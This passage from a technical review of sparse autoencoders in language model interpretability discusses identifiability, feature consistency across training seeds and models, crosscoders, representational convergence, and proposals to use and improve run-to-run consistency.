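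Even after UDR, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) described choosing a model without labels as an open problem. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used UDR to choose the learning rate and other settings of a type of sparse autoencoder trained on language model activations. It reports that models with higher UDR typically recovered the true concepts better.

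### How extra information restores identifiability

Other researchers gave the model information beyond unlabelled images. One approach uses an auxiliary variable, such as the time each example was recorded, and assumes that the factors are independent given this variable.

Suppose size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1 in one period, and the variances are reversed in another. The 45-degree rotation above then produces two variables with a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ in the first period and −1.5 in the second. They are no longer independent within either period, which rules out that rotation. Zietlow and colleagues cite two earlier approaches to making a VAE identifiable. Khemakhem and colleagues used auxiliary variables, and Klindt and colleagues assumed that factors change sparsely over time.

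Labels help more directly, even in small numbers. Estermann and colleagues cite work by Locatello and colleagues in which models with a limited number of labels disentangled better than unsupervised ones. In Estermann and colleagues' own tests, 1,000 labelled images were enough to make training more successful and less variable.

Nelson and colleagues showed that stronger assumptions about the data can replace extra information. They assume that the true factors are independent and not Gaussian, and that equal changes in the factors produce roughly equal changes in the image. The last assumption excludes most of the nonlinear mixing in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because such mixing stretches some distances and shrinks others. The remaining mixing is approximately a rotation, which independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, can undo if the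 factors are not Gaussian.

They tested this by training ordinary autoencoders, without the noise and penalty of a VAE, and applying ICA to the codes. Averaged over four image datasets, this raised the score for whether each latent encodes only one factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. But they followed earlier work in using the true factors to select the best model, so the figures show what the method can achieve when labels are available for that selection.

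### The rotation argument and sparse codes

Rotating an SAE's code usually makes it worse. Suppose one latent has an activation of 3 and another is inactive, so the code is $(3, 0)$. A 45-degree rotation turns it into $(2.12, 2.12)$, which doubles the number of active latents and raises the L1 penalty from 3 to 4.24. The same rotation turns $(0, 3)$ into $(-2.12, 2.12)$, which ReLU and TopK SAEs cannot produce because one activation is negative. The SAE training objective therefore distinguishes between rotations that would be equally good for a Gaussian latent space.

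However, sparsity alone would not make the theorem inapplicable. A factor can have a density sharply peaked near zero and still meet the theorem's conditions, since the percentile conversion works for any density. The resulting $f$ is nonlinear, so the decoder that reproduces the data from the mixed factors is usually nonlinear too. An SAE can't use a nonlinear decoder because its decoder can only add up fixed directions. The combination of linear mixing and non-Gaussian signals also explains why ICA works in that setting but has no general guarantee for nonlinear mixtures.

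An SAE thus builds in the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary, and the uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries show that such an assumption can be sufficient. But trained SAEs are not known to meet the conditions of those theorems. The rotation problem can also return within a group of features that always occur together with freely varying strengths, because only the ban on negative activations limits the choice of axes there.

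The assumption must also fit the data. If a language model represents some concepts as curved surfaces rather than single directions, a linear decoder with a sparse code will still return a dictionary, just as the VAEs still returned axes on the altered images.

### What varied between seeds

The VAE studies and the SAE studies measured different things. Locatello and colleagues compared each run with the true factors and found that the scores varied between runs. Most SAE studies compared runs with each other.

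If two VAEs get clearly different scores for the same factors, they cannot have learned the same representation, since reordering the latents does not affect the scores. But two VAEs with equal scores may still have learned different representations, because each can mix up a different pair of factors and get the same MIG.

The closest SAE counterpart to the 12,000-model study is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, in which scores against the true features hardly varied across five seeds. Together with the retraining results on language models, this suggests that SAEs trained from different seeds tend to be about equally good but learn partly different features, whereas VAEs trained from different seeds often differed in quality. The contrast is tentative because the evidence on SAE quality comes from synthetic data.

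If this holds, finding a good seed, which occupied disentanglement researchers for years, matters less for SAEs. SAE researchers have more reason to ask which features in a dictionary are reliable, because many recur in nearly every run while others almost never do. A VAE with 10 latents leaves less room to separate reliable latents from unreliable ones, since each rotation spoils at least two of them.

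The causes of instability may also differ. For a Gaussian latent space, the theorem describes exact ties that no optimizer could break, though in real VAEs independent noise breaks many of them. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization causes most of the instability that remains in their modified SAEs on real activations, but they add that the dictionaries may be too small. If optimization is the main cause, better training methods could make SAEs substantially more consistent without any labels.

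### Factors in the world and variables in a network

A disentangled representation is supposed to recover the causes of the data, such as the lighting in a photograph. A researcher who has only the photographs cannot change the lighting and take the picture again. An SAE is supposed to recover variables inside a language model, and a researcher who has the whole model can run it on any text, inspect its weights, and edit an activation to see how the output changes.

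Researchers can easily write two sentences that differ only in language or only in tense and compare a language model's activations on them. Such comparisons could supply the extra information that disentanglement researchers had to add. Locatello and colleagues suggest interaction with the environment and knowledge of which examples belong together as promising approaches. Editing activations could also expose a latent that blends two features, because editing along each feature's own direction would change a different aspect of the output. The researcher would have to know which directions to try, however.

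Standard SAE training uses only activations, so it is as unsupervised as training a VAE on unlabelled images. Access to the model gives researchers better ways to check a dictionary after training, but it does not make retrained SAEs learn the same features.

That access also does not guarantee that there is one correct list to find. Even in disentanglement, where the factors seem obvious, Duan and colleagues point out that several sets of factors may be equally valid. Colour can be described by hue, saturation and brightness or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a score that treats one description as the truth penalizes a model that learned the other. Two SAEs might likewise divide a concept in different but equally valid ways, which would fit Paulo and Belrose's view of SAEs.

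Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as necessary for finding true concepts, and the history of disentanglement research suggests that it is not sufficient. The VAEs that Estermann and colleagues selected for agreement had reliably learned the most visible factors but missed the rest. SAEs trained on synthetic data also tend to learn the more common features, so the features that recur most reliably across SAEs trained on a language model may be a biased sample of the model's features.

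None of the SAE retraining studies described here yet includes a direct equivalent of the experiment with altered images. Researchers could create one by adding a small, structured disturbance to a language model's activations that leaves the model's known features recoverable, then retraining SAEs from several seeds. If the SAEs still agreed with each other but no longer matched those features, their agreement would reflect the method's bias more than the model's variables.

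## Whether different models share features

If an SAE's features are variables that a language model uses, similar models may have many of the same features. Universality is the claim that different networks learn the same features. The latest evidence seems to conflict. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) reports that 99.98% of one small model's features align well with those of a model with a different architecture. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence between networks disappeared once they corrected for chance.

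These papers test different claims, which people often treat as one:

- Similar geometry means that two models arrange inputs or features in similar patterns, so that things close together in one model are close together in the other.
- Some matching features means that a number of features in one model have counterparts in the other that respond to the same text.
- The same dictionary means that nearly every feature of each model has a counterpart in the other.

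Similar geometry does not imply the same dictionary. The retraining experiments showed that dictionaries can differ considerably even between two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model, where the input activations, and therefore their geometry, are identical.

### Why decoder vectors cannot be compared directly

Cosine similarity often can't be used to compare decoder vectors from different models because the vectors have different numbers of entries. For example, they have 512 entries for Pythia-70M and 768 for Pythia-160M.

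Equal dimensions don't solve the problem. Suppose we rotate every vector in a model's residual stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it so that they undo the rotation. Apart from details of normalization, the model computes the same function as before, but all its feature directions have changed. Two models trained from different seeds have no reason to settle on the same axes. Their directions for French text could be nearly perpendicular even if the feature plays the same role in both. (A fine-tuned model is an exception, because it starts from the axes of the original.)

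Researchers compare features across models with different activation spaces in four ways. They can run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations, or compare the distances between features within each model, which a rotation leaves unchanged. They can also learn a map from one model's activation space to the other's, or train a single dictionary on both models' activations.

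### Matching features by what they respond to

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each, then matched every feature of the first transformer to the feature of the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons matched the same way.

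Features that respond to the same text can affect the model's output differently. In a one-layer model, a feature's logit weights show approximately how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Two matched features for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of 0.23. Two others responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated.

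That disagreement was mostly noise. Both "pone" features strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and they differed in their small effects on thousands of implausible tokens. Bricken and colleagues then weighted each feature's activations by its effect on the next token in the text. By this measure, features that were active on the same text also tended to help predict the same tokens.

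"Towards Monosemanticity" describes agreement between two similar transformers as the "most minimal version of universality". It also reports features that resemble ones found in other models, including features for hexadecimal numbers, German text and places in Australia. These resemblances suggest that some features are widespread, but they are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate what share of features recurs.

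The median of 0.72 supports the claim that some features match. It is less clear why the others matched poorly. Bricken and colleagues point out that the two transformers may have learned different features, or that the two SAEs may have split the same features differently.

### Separating differences between models from differences between SAEs

SAEs trained separately on the same model don't find all the same features, so SAEs trained on two different models would differ even if the models had identical features. A cross-model score therefore needs to be compared with the score for two SAEs trained on one model from different seeds. Without that baseline, we could mistake the SAEs' instability for a difference between the models.

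*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provides this baseline. It compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state space model. A transformer accesses earlier tokens directly, whereas a state space model carries information about them forward in a fixed-size state. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

Wang and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of each model. They recorded activations on a million tokens of web text and found the highest correlation between each Pythia feature and any Mamba feature. They then repeated the search in a Pythia-160M trained from another seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia:

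| Where they searched for a match | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The Mamba score is 0.26 below a perfect 1. Changing only the SAEs lowers the score by 0.19, training Pythia from another seed lowers it by a further 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only 0.02 more. This breakdown is rough, because effects on average best matches need not add up. Still, about three quarters of the apparent disagreement between models could be due to the SAEs.

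For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the retrained Pythia. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its match around the twelfth of Mamba's 24 layers.

The architecture may matter slightly more than these averages suggest. Wang and colleagues searched all layers for the best match, and Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and 295,000 in the retrained Pythia.

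A cross-model score also needs a baseline from untrained networks, because shared text can create shared features even when the networks have learned nothing. Earlier results showed that SAEs can learn latents for single words even from random networks. If two such networks use the same tokenizer, their latents for the same word would be active on the same tokens and correlate almost perfectly.

Wang and colleagues' best matches were mostly of this simple type. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature, and the pairs with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single word, prefix, punctuation mark or digit. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. None of the comparisons used untrained networks, so we don't know how much of the 0.74 would remain without training.

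Complex features may also differ most between models. When GPT-4o rated the complexity of Pythia's features, simpler ones had better matches in both Mamba and the retrained Pythia. This relationship was weaker for new SAEs trained on the same model. Changing the model may therefore affect complex features more than the small difference in averages suggests.

Wang and colleagues did find one similarity beyond features for individual words. Transformers continue repeated patterns using a well-studied mechanism called the induction circuit, which predicts B after "A B … A". The researchers replaced selected activations in Mamba, observed the effect on its prediction, and found that it continues patterns in a similar way. Both models combine information about neighbouring tokens and retrieve it when the first token reappears, although Mamba stores the information one position later. This is good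 evidence of a shared algorithm, but only for one mechanism.

Nagaraj's newer comparison of Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M is harder to interpret. It measures alignment over 10 million tokens by Jaccard similarity, the overlap of two sets as a share of their union. It reports that 99.98% of Mamba features cluster towards the upper end of the observed range, which doesn't by itself show how closely the pairs match. The abstract calls the evidence preliminary and mentions no same-model or untrained-model baseline. Since SAEs retrained on one model leave many latents unmatched, near-perfect agreement between different models is more likely to come from how similarity was measured than from a shared dictionary.

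### Comparing the geometry of feature spaces

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features have similar relations to one another in different models. They paired features by activation correlation, then discarded pairs that mainly responded to punctuation, spaces or padding and pairs whose strongest tokens had nothing in common. They also removed cases in which several features had the same partner. For the remaining pairs, they compared the decoder vectors in two ways:

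- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within each model, then correlates the two sets of distances. If the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model and far apart in the other, the score falls.
- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions. It then finds the linear combinations of those directions that correlate best across the paired features and averages their correlations.

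SVCCA is the more lenient measure because it can both rotate and stretch one space to fit the other, which makes it close to learning a linear map between the models.

Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 but RSA was 0.195. Random pairings of the same features scored 0.009 and 0.0004, so chance explains neither result. A linear map seems to partly align the two models' features, but the distances between features agree only weakly. Middle layers generally had the highest scores.

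Some groups of related features were also similar across models. For 24 emotion features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 with shuffled pairs. For country features in two Gemma models, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17 with shuffled pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These scores describe only the features that survived the filters, typically about 20% of the pairs. The filters can also change the scores greatly. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing features that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. The results are therefore evidence of similar geometry among selected matching features, not across whole dictionaries. Lan and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs consistently learn the same universal features.

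They also compared SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, but the results don't clearly show how high the main scores could be. The average SVCCA between corresponding layers was 0.376 on Pythia-70M and, after filtering, 0.94 on a one-layer model of children's stories. The Pythia SAEs in this test were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs in the main comparison. They didn't retrain an SAE for Gemma, so we can't tell whether 0.70 is close to the highest score two Gemma SAEs could reach.

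Their test with random weights has a similar limitation. They trained SAEs on a Pythia-70M whose weights were random except for the token embeddings, and compared them with SAEs on the trained model. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This shows that a random network doesn't reproduce the trained model's feature geometry. We would need to compare two random networks with each other to measure how much agreement comes from the text and tokenizer alone. The SAEs in this test were also weak, since comparisons between trained models using SAEs of this kind kept only 2% to 4% of pairs.

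Agreement between a model and its fine-tuned version is less surprising, because one is derived from the other. Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version had an SVCCA of 0.84 at layer 12, and about half the pairs remained. For Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, some of the agreement may also arise because Gemma Scope's SAEs reportedly share starting weights.

The three main studies differ in which baselines they include:

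| Study | Models | New SAE seed on the same model | Untrained network | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Two one-layer transformers | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison | Some matching features |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | Yes | No | Some matching features |
| Lan and colleagues | Several pairs of transformers | Yes, but for different SAEs | Compared only with a trained network | Similar geometry among selected features |

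None of them shows that two models have the same dictionary. Even a high average correlation between each feature and its nearest match in the other model cannot establish this, because several features in one model may match the same feature in the other.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on several models at once. Each input gets a single code $z$, and each model $m$ has its own decoder:

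$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b^{(m)} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{(m)} .$$

Latent $i$ has the same activation for every model but a separate decoder vector $d_i^{(m)}$ for each model $m$. Any two models' decoder vectors for a feature are therefore already paired, even if the models have different dimensions.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use this design to look for concepts that several vision models share. It is a practical way to find candidates, but it partly assumes universality, because training has to reconstruct every model's activations from one code and so rewards latents that are useful for more than one model. Finding shared latents this way is therefore weaker evidence that models share features than finding the same features in SAEs trained separately.

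Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Crosscoders combine activations from several layers or models into one code. One use is model diffing, or identifying what changed between two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. If a latent's decoder vector is long for the chat model and nearly zero for the base model, the latent appears to represent something that chat training added.

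That inference can fail because of the sparsity penalty. In the original design, the penalty for each latent is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors, so using the latent in a second model costs extra. Consider a feature that is present in the base model with strength $c$, and suppose the latent's activation $z$ is fixed by the chat model. Training chooses the length $a$ of the base decoder vector to minimize

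$$(c - za)^2 + \lambda z a .$$

The best choice is $za = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. A feature that is weak in the base model can therefore look absent from it.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this complete shrinkage and shows that it occurs in practice. For some latents that seemed specific to the chat model, the missing direction was still present in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model. The paper also reports signs of latent decoupling, in which the base model's decoder represents the same content through other latents. Most of the apparently chat-only latents were truly specific to the chat model in a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, but not in one trained with an L1 penalty, which BatchTopK does not use.

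In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, another preliminary note, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report that latents seemingly exclusive to one model tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to unrelated things. Counting these latents would therefore be a poor way to measure how many features the models don't share.

Crosscoders can also make features look more widely shared than they are. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, examined crosscoders trained across the layers of one model. On average, only one or two layers effectively determined a latent's activation, even though its decoder vectors had similar lengths across the layers, which would suggest that the feature was present in all of them. The result concerns layers rather than separate models, but it gives reason to doubt that similar decoder lengths show that two models share a feature.

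The method is better justified when the networks share a training history. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trains a crosscoder on snapshots of one model from different points in its training, to follow how features emerge and change. But the crosscoder still has its own random seed, so researchers would need to retrain it with a different seed and check that the classification stays the same to establish that a feature is shared or exclusive.

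### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a broader argument for universality that does not depend on SAEs. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network processes images and the other processes text. To test this, they gave pairs of networks corresponding inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and measured whether the networks arranged those inputs in similar ways.

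Some of their measures are global, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. Others are local, such as mutual $k$-nearest neighbours, which finds the $k$ inputs closest to a given input in each network and computes the proportion that appear in both lists.

Gröger and colleagues showed that network size can inflate the global scores. With many dimensions and few inputs, chance correlations add up. By a rough calculation, two sets of independent Gaussian noise with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs have a linear CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. It is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs.

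Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more layer pairs, so the highest score tends to rise even if the networks have nothing in common.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer corresponded to those of the other. They repeated the whole analysis many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and found the threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

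$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 thus becomes 0.2, and any score at or below the threshold becomes zero.

The calibrated comparison covered 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After calibration, that correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations became more similar to those of vision models in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs.

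Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement because global convergence would imply local convergence, but not the reverse. They also caution that their method can test for convergence above chance but cannot prove that global convergence is absent.

Local and global measures differ in more than scale. Nearest-neighbour scores use only the ranking of distances, while CKA depends on their sizes, so a contrast between their results could come from either difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the two differences by testing both relations and distances at local and global scales. Its subtitle, *Structure over Geometry*, indicates that it favours relations as what converges.

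Shared neighbourhoods are evidence for a limited form of similar geometry, but they don't show that models share features. Two networks could both place a sentence about wheat closest to one about barley while using different directions to represent crops, farming and food. Lim and colleagues compare shared neighbourhoods to their own finding that features in crowded parts of a dictionary recur more often. They call this only an analogy, because their neighbourhoods consist of decoder vectors, while Gröger and colleagues' consist of inputs.

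### What shared features would show

Bricken and colleagues argue that recurrence in another model makes a feature less likely to be an artifact of dictionary learning. Models trained from different seeds have unrelated axes, so a match between their SAEs can't arise merely because both latents stayed near the same starting direction. But the models in these experiments were similar in ways that language models in general are not. Bricken and colleagues used the same data and architecture for both transformers. Wang and colleagues changed the architecture but kept the data and tokenizer. Lan and colleagues compared only transformers with the same tokenizer, because they needed to correlate activations token by token.

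The "pone" feature shows how much the data can matter. It was active on about 0.02% of tokens because the Pile contains many scientific papers, and both transformers had learned to predict their citations. Such a feature might not help a model trained on novels. The match is still genuine, since a model trained on the Pile should have variables that help it predict the Pile, but the feature may be universal only among models trained on similar text.

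Using the same SAE method on both models is a more serious problem. SAEs trained on two different models can both merge features that always occur together, just as two runs on one model can. The merged latents would match almost perfectly, even though neither represents a single variable in its model.

A failure to match is also hard to interpret, because the models may have different features or one SAE may have missed a feature that both models have. Disagreement across models is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than disagreement across seeds on one model, where the features to be found are the same.

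A more demanding test would compare models trained on different text with different tokenizers, and measure agreement on text that neither model had seen. Researchers could align the activations by word instead of by token. They would train several SAEs on each model, include pairs of untrained networks, and report results for complex features separately from those for single-word features. They could also remove each matched pair of features, one from each model, and check whether the two models' predictions changed in the same way. A match that passed this test would be much harder to attribute to shared data or tokenization, though the SAEs could still have merged the same features in both models.

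## Consistency as an evaluation criterion and a training goal

To interpret a comparison between models, we need to know how much SAEs trained on a single model differ from each other. Song and colleagues want SAE developers to routinely report this difference alongside the usual measures of reconstruction error and sparsity. Other groups have changed how SAEs are trained so that different seeds produce more similar features.

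### The proposal and how it softened

A researcher trains the same SAE configuration two or three times from different seeds, computes PW-MCC for each pair of runs, and reports the mean.

One reason Song and colleagues give is that reconstruction error can't identify the best sparsity. A TopK SAE reconstructs better as $k$ grows, whereas agreement should fall when $k$ is too large or too small. They also point out that groups share trained SAEs and descriptions of their latents, which are more useful if they don't depend on the chance details of one training run. Some common techniques, such as combining latents from several SAEs, also assume that the latents can be matched.

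The evidence for choosing $k$ by agreement is weaker than it looks. In the supporting experiment, each sample had eight dimensions and combined eight of 40 true features, and recovery of those features was best at $k = 8$. Any eight linearly independent decoder vectors can exactly reconstruct every point in an eight-dimensional space, regardless of which features produced it, so the peak may reflect the number of dimensions and not the true sparsity. Song and colleagues warn that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean that the runs consistently recover an incomplete set of features. On Pythia-160M, the smallest $k$ they tried had the highest PW-MCC but the worst reconstruction, so choosing $k$ by PW-MCC alone would have selected that setting.

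The 2025 version of *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues) called consistency an "essential evaluation criterion". It claimed that training a TopK SAE directly optimizes the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, and that this explains why such SAEs can be consistent. The 2026 version says only that the conditions would be sufficient, and adds that nobody can verify one of them on real activations.

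In the 2026 version, Song and colleagues also recommend computing the score for new designs, benchmarks and SAEs that others will reuse. They say that someone applying an established design to a single question may do better to use the available compute for longer training or a wider search for good settings, and should then list the missing score as a limitation. However, they only partly soften their position, since they still call high consistency an "achievable and necessary standard" in the conclusion.

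Two of the 2025 arguments concerned efficiency and trust. If features recur, researchers can reuse their descriptions after retraining an SAE. This saves work for anyone who retrains often, but only a limited amount at the levels of agreement found so far. When two SAEs strictly share 42% of their features, researchers may have to redo more than half the descriptions.

The argument about trust concerns SAEs trained on private text. Because outsiders can't examine the text that activates a latent, the 2025 paper suggests that the latent's description would be more credible if the latent recurred across runs. But outsiders can't repeat the training either, so they would also have to trust the developer's consistency score. Even a correct score would show only that the latent was not an accident of one run, and its description could still be wrong. The 2026 version does not include this argument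 among its reasons.

### Cost and current practice

Most of the compute goes to training. Each of Song and colleagues' SAEs took up to two days to train on one A100 GPU, while comparing two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on a CPU. On Pythia, they trained seven designs at six sparsity settings with three seeds each, for a total of 126 SAEs instead of the 42 needed for a single seed. Searching with one seed and repeating only the best few settings with more seeds would take less compute.

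Several of these groups use the SAEBench benchmark, but the scores they report from it each evaluate one SAE at a time and don't compare SAEs trained with different seeds. The scores include how well latents predict known concepts, how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions, and what happens when a researcher sets chosen latents to zero. Nelson and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook all measured agreement between seeds separately.

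Not every public SAE collection can be used to measure agreement between seeds. Gemma Scope reportedly used one initial seed throughout, so a user would have to train new SAEs to make the comparison. Paulo and Belrose released the SAEs they trained from different seeds, so others can test new matching rules without repeating the training.

### Whether disagreement is a defect

If Paulo and Belrose are right that an SAE provides one useful decomposition among many, ranking SAEs by consistency could penalize harmless differences.

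Song and colleagues respond to this skepticism by pointing out that TopK SAEs can reach high agreement, with a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This is a good argument against the view that SAEs are hopelessly unstable. It doesn't show that the decomposition the runs agree on is the only good one, because a training method can return the same one of many equally good dictionaries every time.

Whether low consistency matters depends on the claim a researcher is making. Song and colleagues argue that steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output, relies on features being well defined across runs. But a researcher can test steering directly. If adding a particular decoder vector reliably makes a model write more formally, it does so even if another SAE has no similar latent. Publishing the vector lets others reproduce the result.

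A claim about what the model contains is more vulnerable. Suppose a researcher searches one SAE for a feature representing deception and finds none. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that a single run probably misses some interpretable features, so the absence of a feature from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. With a consistency score, readers would at least know about this problem, but repeating the search in several SAEs would be better.

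Song and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that low consistency does not rule out useful exploratory work and that high consistency does not guarantee meaningful or complete features. This narrows the disagreement, so both sides can accept a latent as a practical tool after one run. But claiming to have listed the model's features requires agreement between runs as well as other evidence.

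### Rare features and other kinds of agreement

Rare features tend to recur less reliably, so a researcher who optimizes for PW-MCC has an incentive to remove them. In the Pythia-160M frequency data given earlier, deleting every matched pair active on fewer than 54 tokens per million would remove about a sixth of the dictionary and raise the mean cosine from 0.83 to 0.85 without improving the remaining features.

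Song and colleagues warn that features representing minority groups, languages with little training text or unusual behaviors may be less consistent, and that researchers who trust only consistent features could overlook them. In safety work, a rare behavior may be what the researcher is looking for. Reporting agreement separately for common and rare features, as Song and colleagues do, makes such losses easier to see. Reporting how many latents are active at all would also help.

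Another objection is that PW-MCC requires individual vectors to match. Suppose two runs each represent the same plane with two perpendicular latents, but one pair is rotated 45 degrees from the other. Their PW-MCC is 0.71. If the model uses the plane as a whole, this score exaggerates the disagreement. Song and colleagues list subspace alignment and functional similarity as alternatives that may suit some purposes better.

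Subspace measures can instead overstate consistency. Any two dictionaries that span the whole activation space have identical spans, even if none of their latents match. A subspace score is informative only for small groups of latents, and researchers need a way to choose those groups that doesn't assume the answer. Functional measures are harder to satisfy. In Li's ablation tests on vision encoders, many latents with similar decoder vectors could not replace one another.

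The codes must also agree, which PW-MCC does not measure. In one of Nelson and colleagues' comparisons below, the design with the highest dictionary agreement does not have the highest code agreement.

### Restricting what an SAE can learn

The most direct way to make runs agree is to give each run fewer possible solutions. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require each decoder vector to be a weighted average of data points, with no negative weights. This prevents latents from pointing in directions far from any activation. According to Nelson and colleagues, Fel and colleagues found that this constraint improved dictionary agreement. However, it may make reconstruction worse. The original tests used vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction when they tried the method on text.

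Another approach gives the latents a fixed order. Sophie Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE so that the first few latents alone give a reasonable reconstruction, the next few improve it, and so on. Swapping the first latent with the hundredth then increases the loss, so the order is no longer arbitrary. In their summary of this work, Gerasimov and colleagues report that it improves consistency.

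Their own experiments on GPT-2 included a related design, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity. With 64 active latents, 72% of its features were stable and 3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK, but it explained slightly less variance (87.6% compared with 89.2%). Nesting doesn't always help, though, since the nested Matryoshka SAEs in Song and colleagues' tests agreed less than the BatchTopK SAEs they resemble.

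Gerasimov and colleagues also changed how the loss measures error. Ordinary squared error gives most weight to directions in which activations vary widely, so features in other directions receive little training signal. For a reconstruction error $r$ and an activation covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they used the loss

$$r^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha} r .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary squared error. Increasing $\alpha$ towards 1 gives more weight to directions with little variance. This reduced the share of unstable features but substantially worsened explained variance.

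Jedryszek and Crook tried a much simpler restriction, a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They fixed the decoder vectors at length one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder. A latent that contributes little to the reconstruction then adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so training reduces it to zero.

On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the strictly shared fraction among living latents from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ it left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared features rose much less sharply than the fraction, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. The SAEs without the penalty were also unusually inconsistent compared with those of Paulo and Belrose, so the penalty may help less in SAEs that are already more consistent.

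Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from reducing the dictionary to a suitable size. Testing this would require a comparison with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents, which they did not run. If the smaller SAE agreed equally well, the penalty would still be a convenient way to choose a dictionary size, but it would not have made individual features easier to identify.

Two other methods change the training process or the training text. Mutual feature regularization trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. FaithfulSAE trains SAEs on text that the language model generated, because ordinary SAE training text may contain material unlike anything in the model's own training data.

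### Changing the encoder and separating the latents

Nelson and colleagues designed their identifiable SAE (iSAE) to address the obstacles that their uniqueness theorem exposed. They made three successive changes to a TopK SAE.

The first, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ activations with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, so one latent can represent a feature that points in either direction.

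The iSAE adds a penalty on overlap between decoder vectors. For each input, it penalizes the squared cosines between the decoder vectors of the $2k$ latents with the strongest responses, which are the ones the encoder is most likely to confuse. On Pythia-160M, the penalty lowered the average overlap measure from 0.183 to 0.114.

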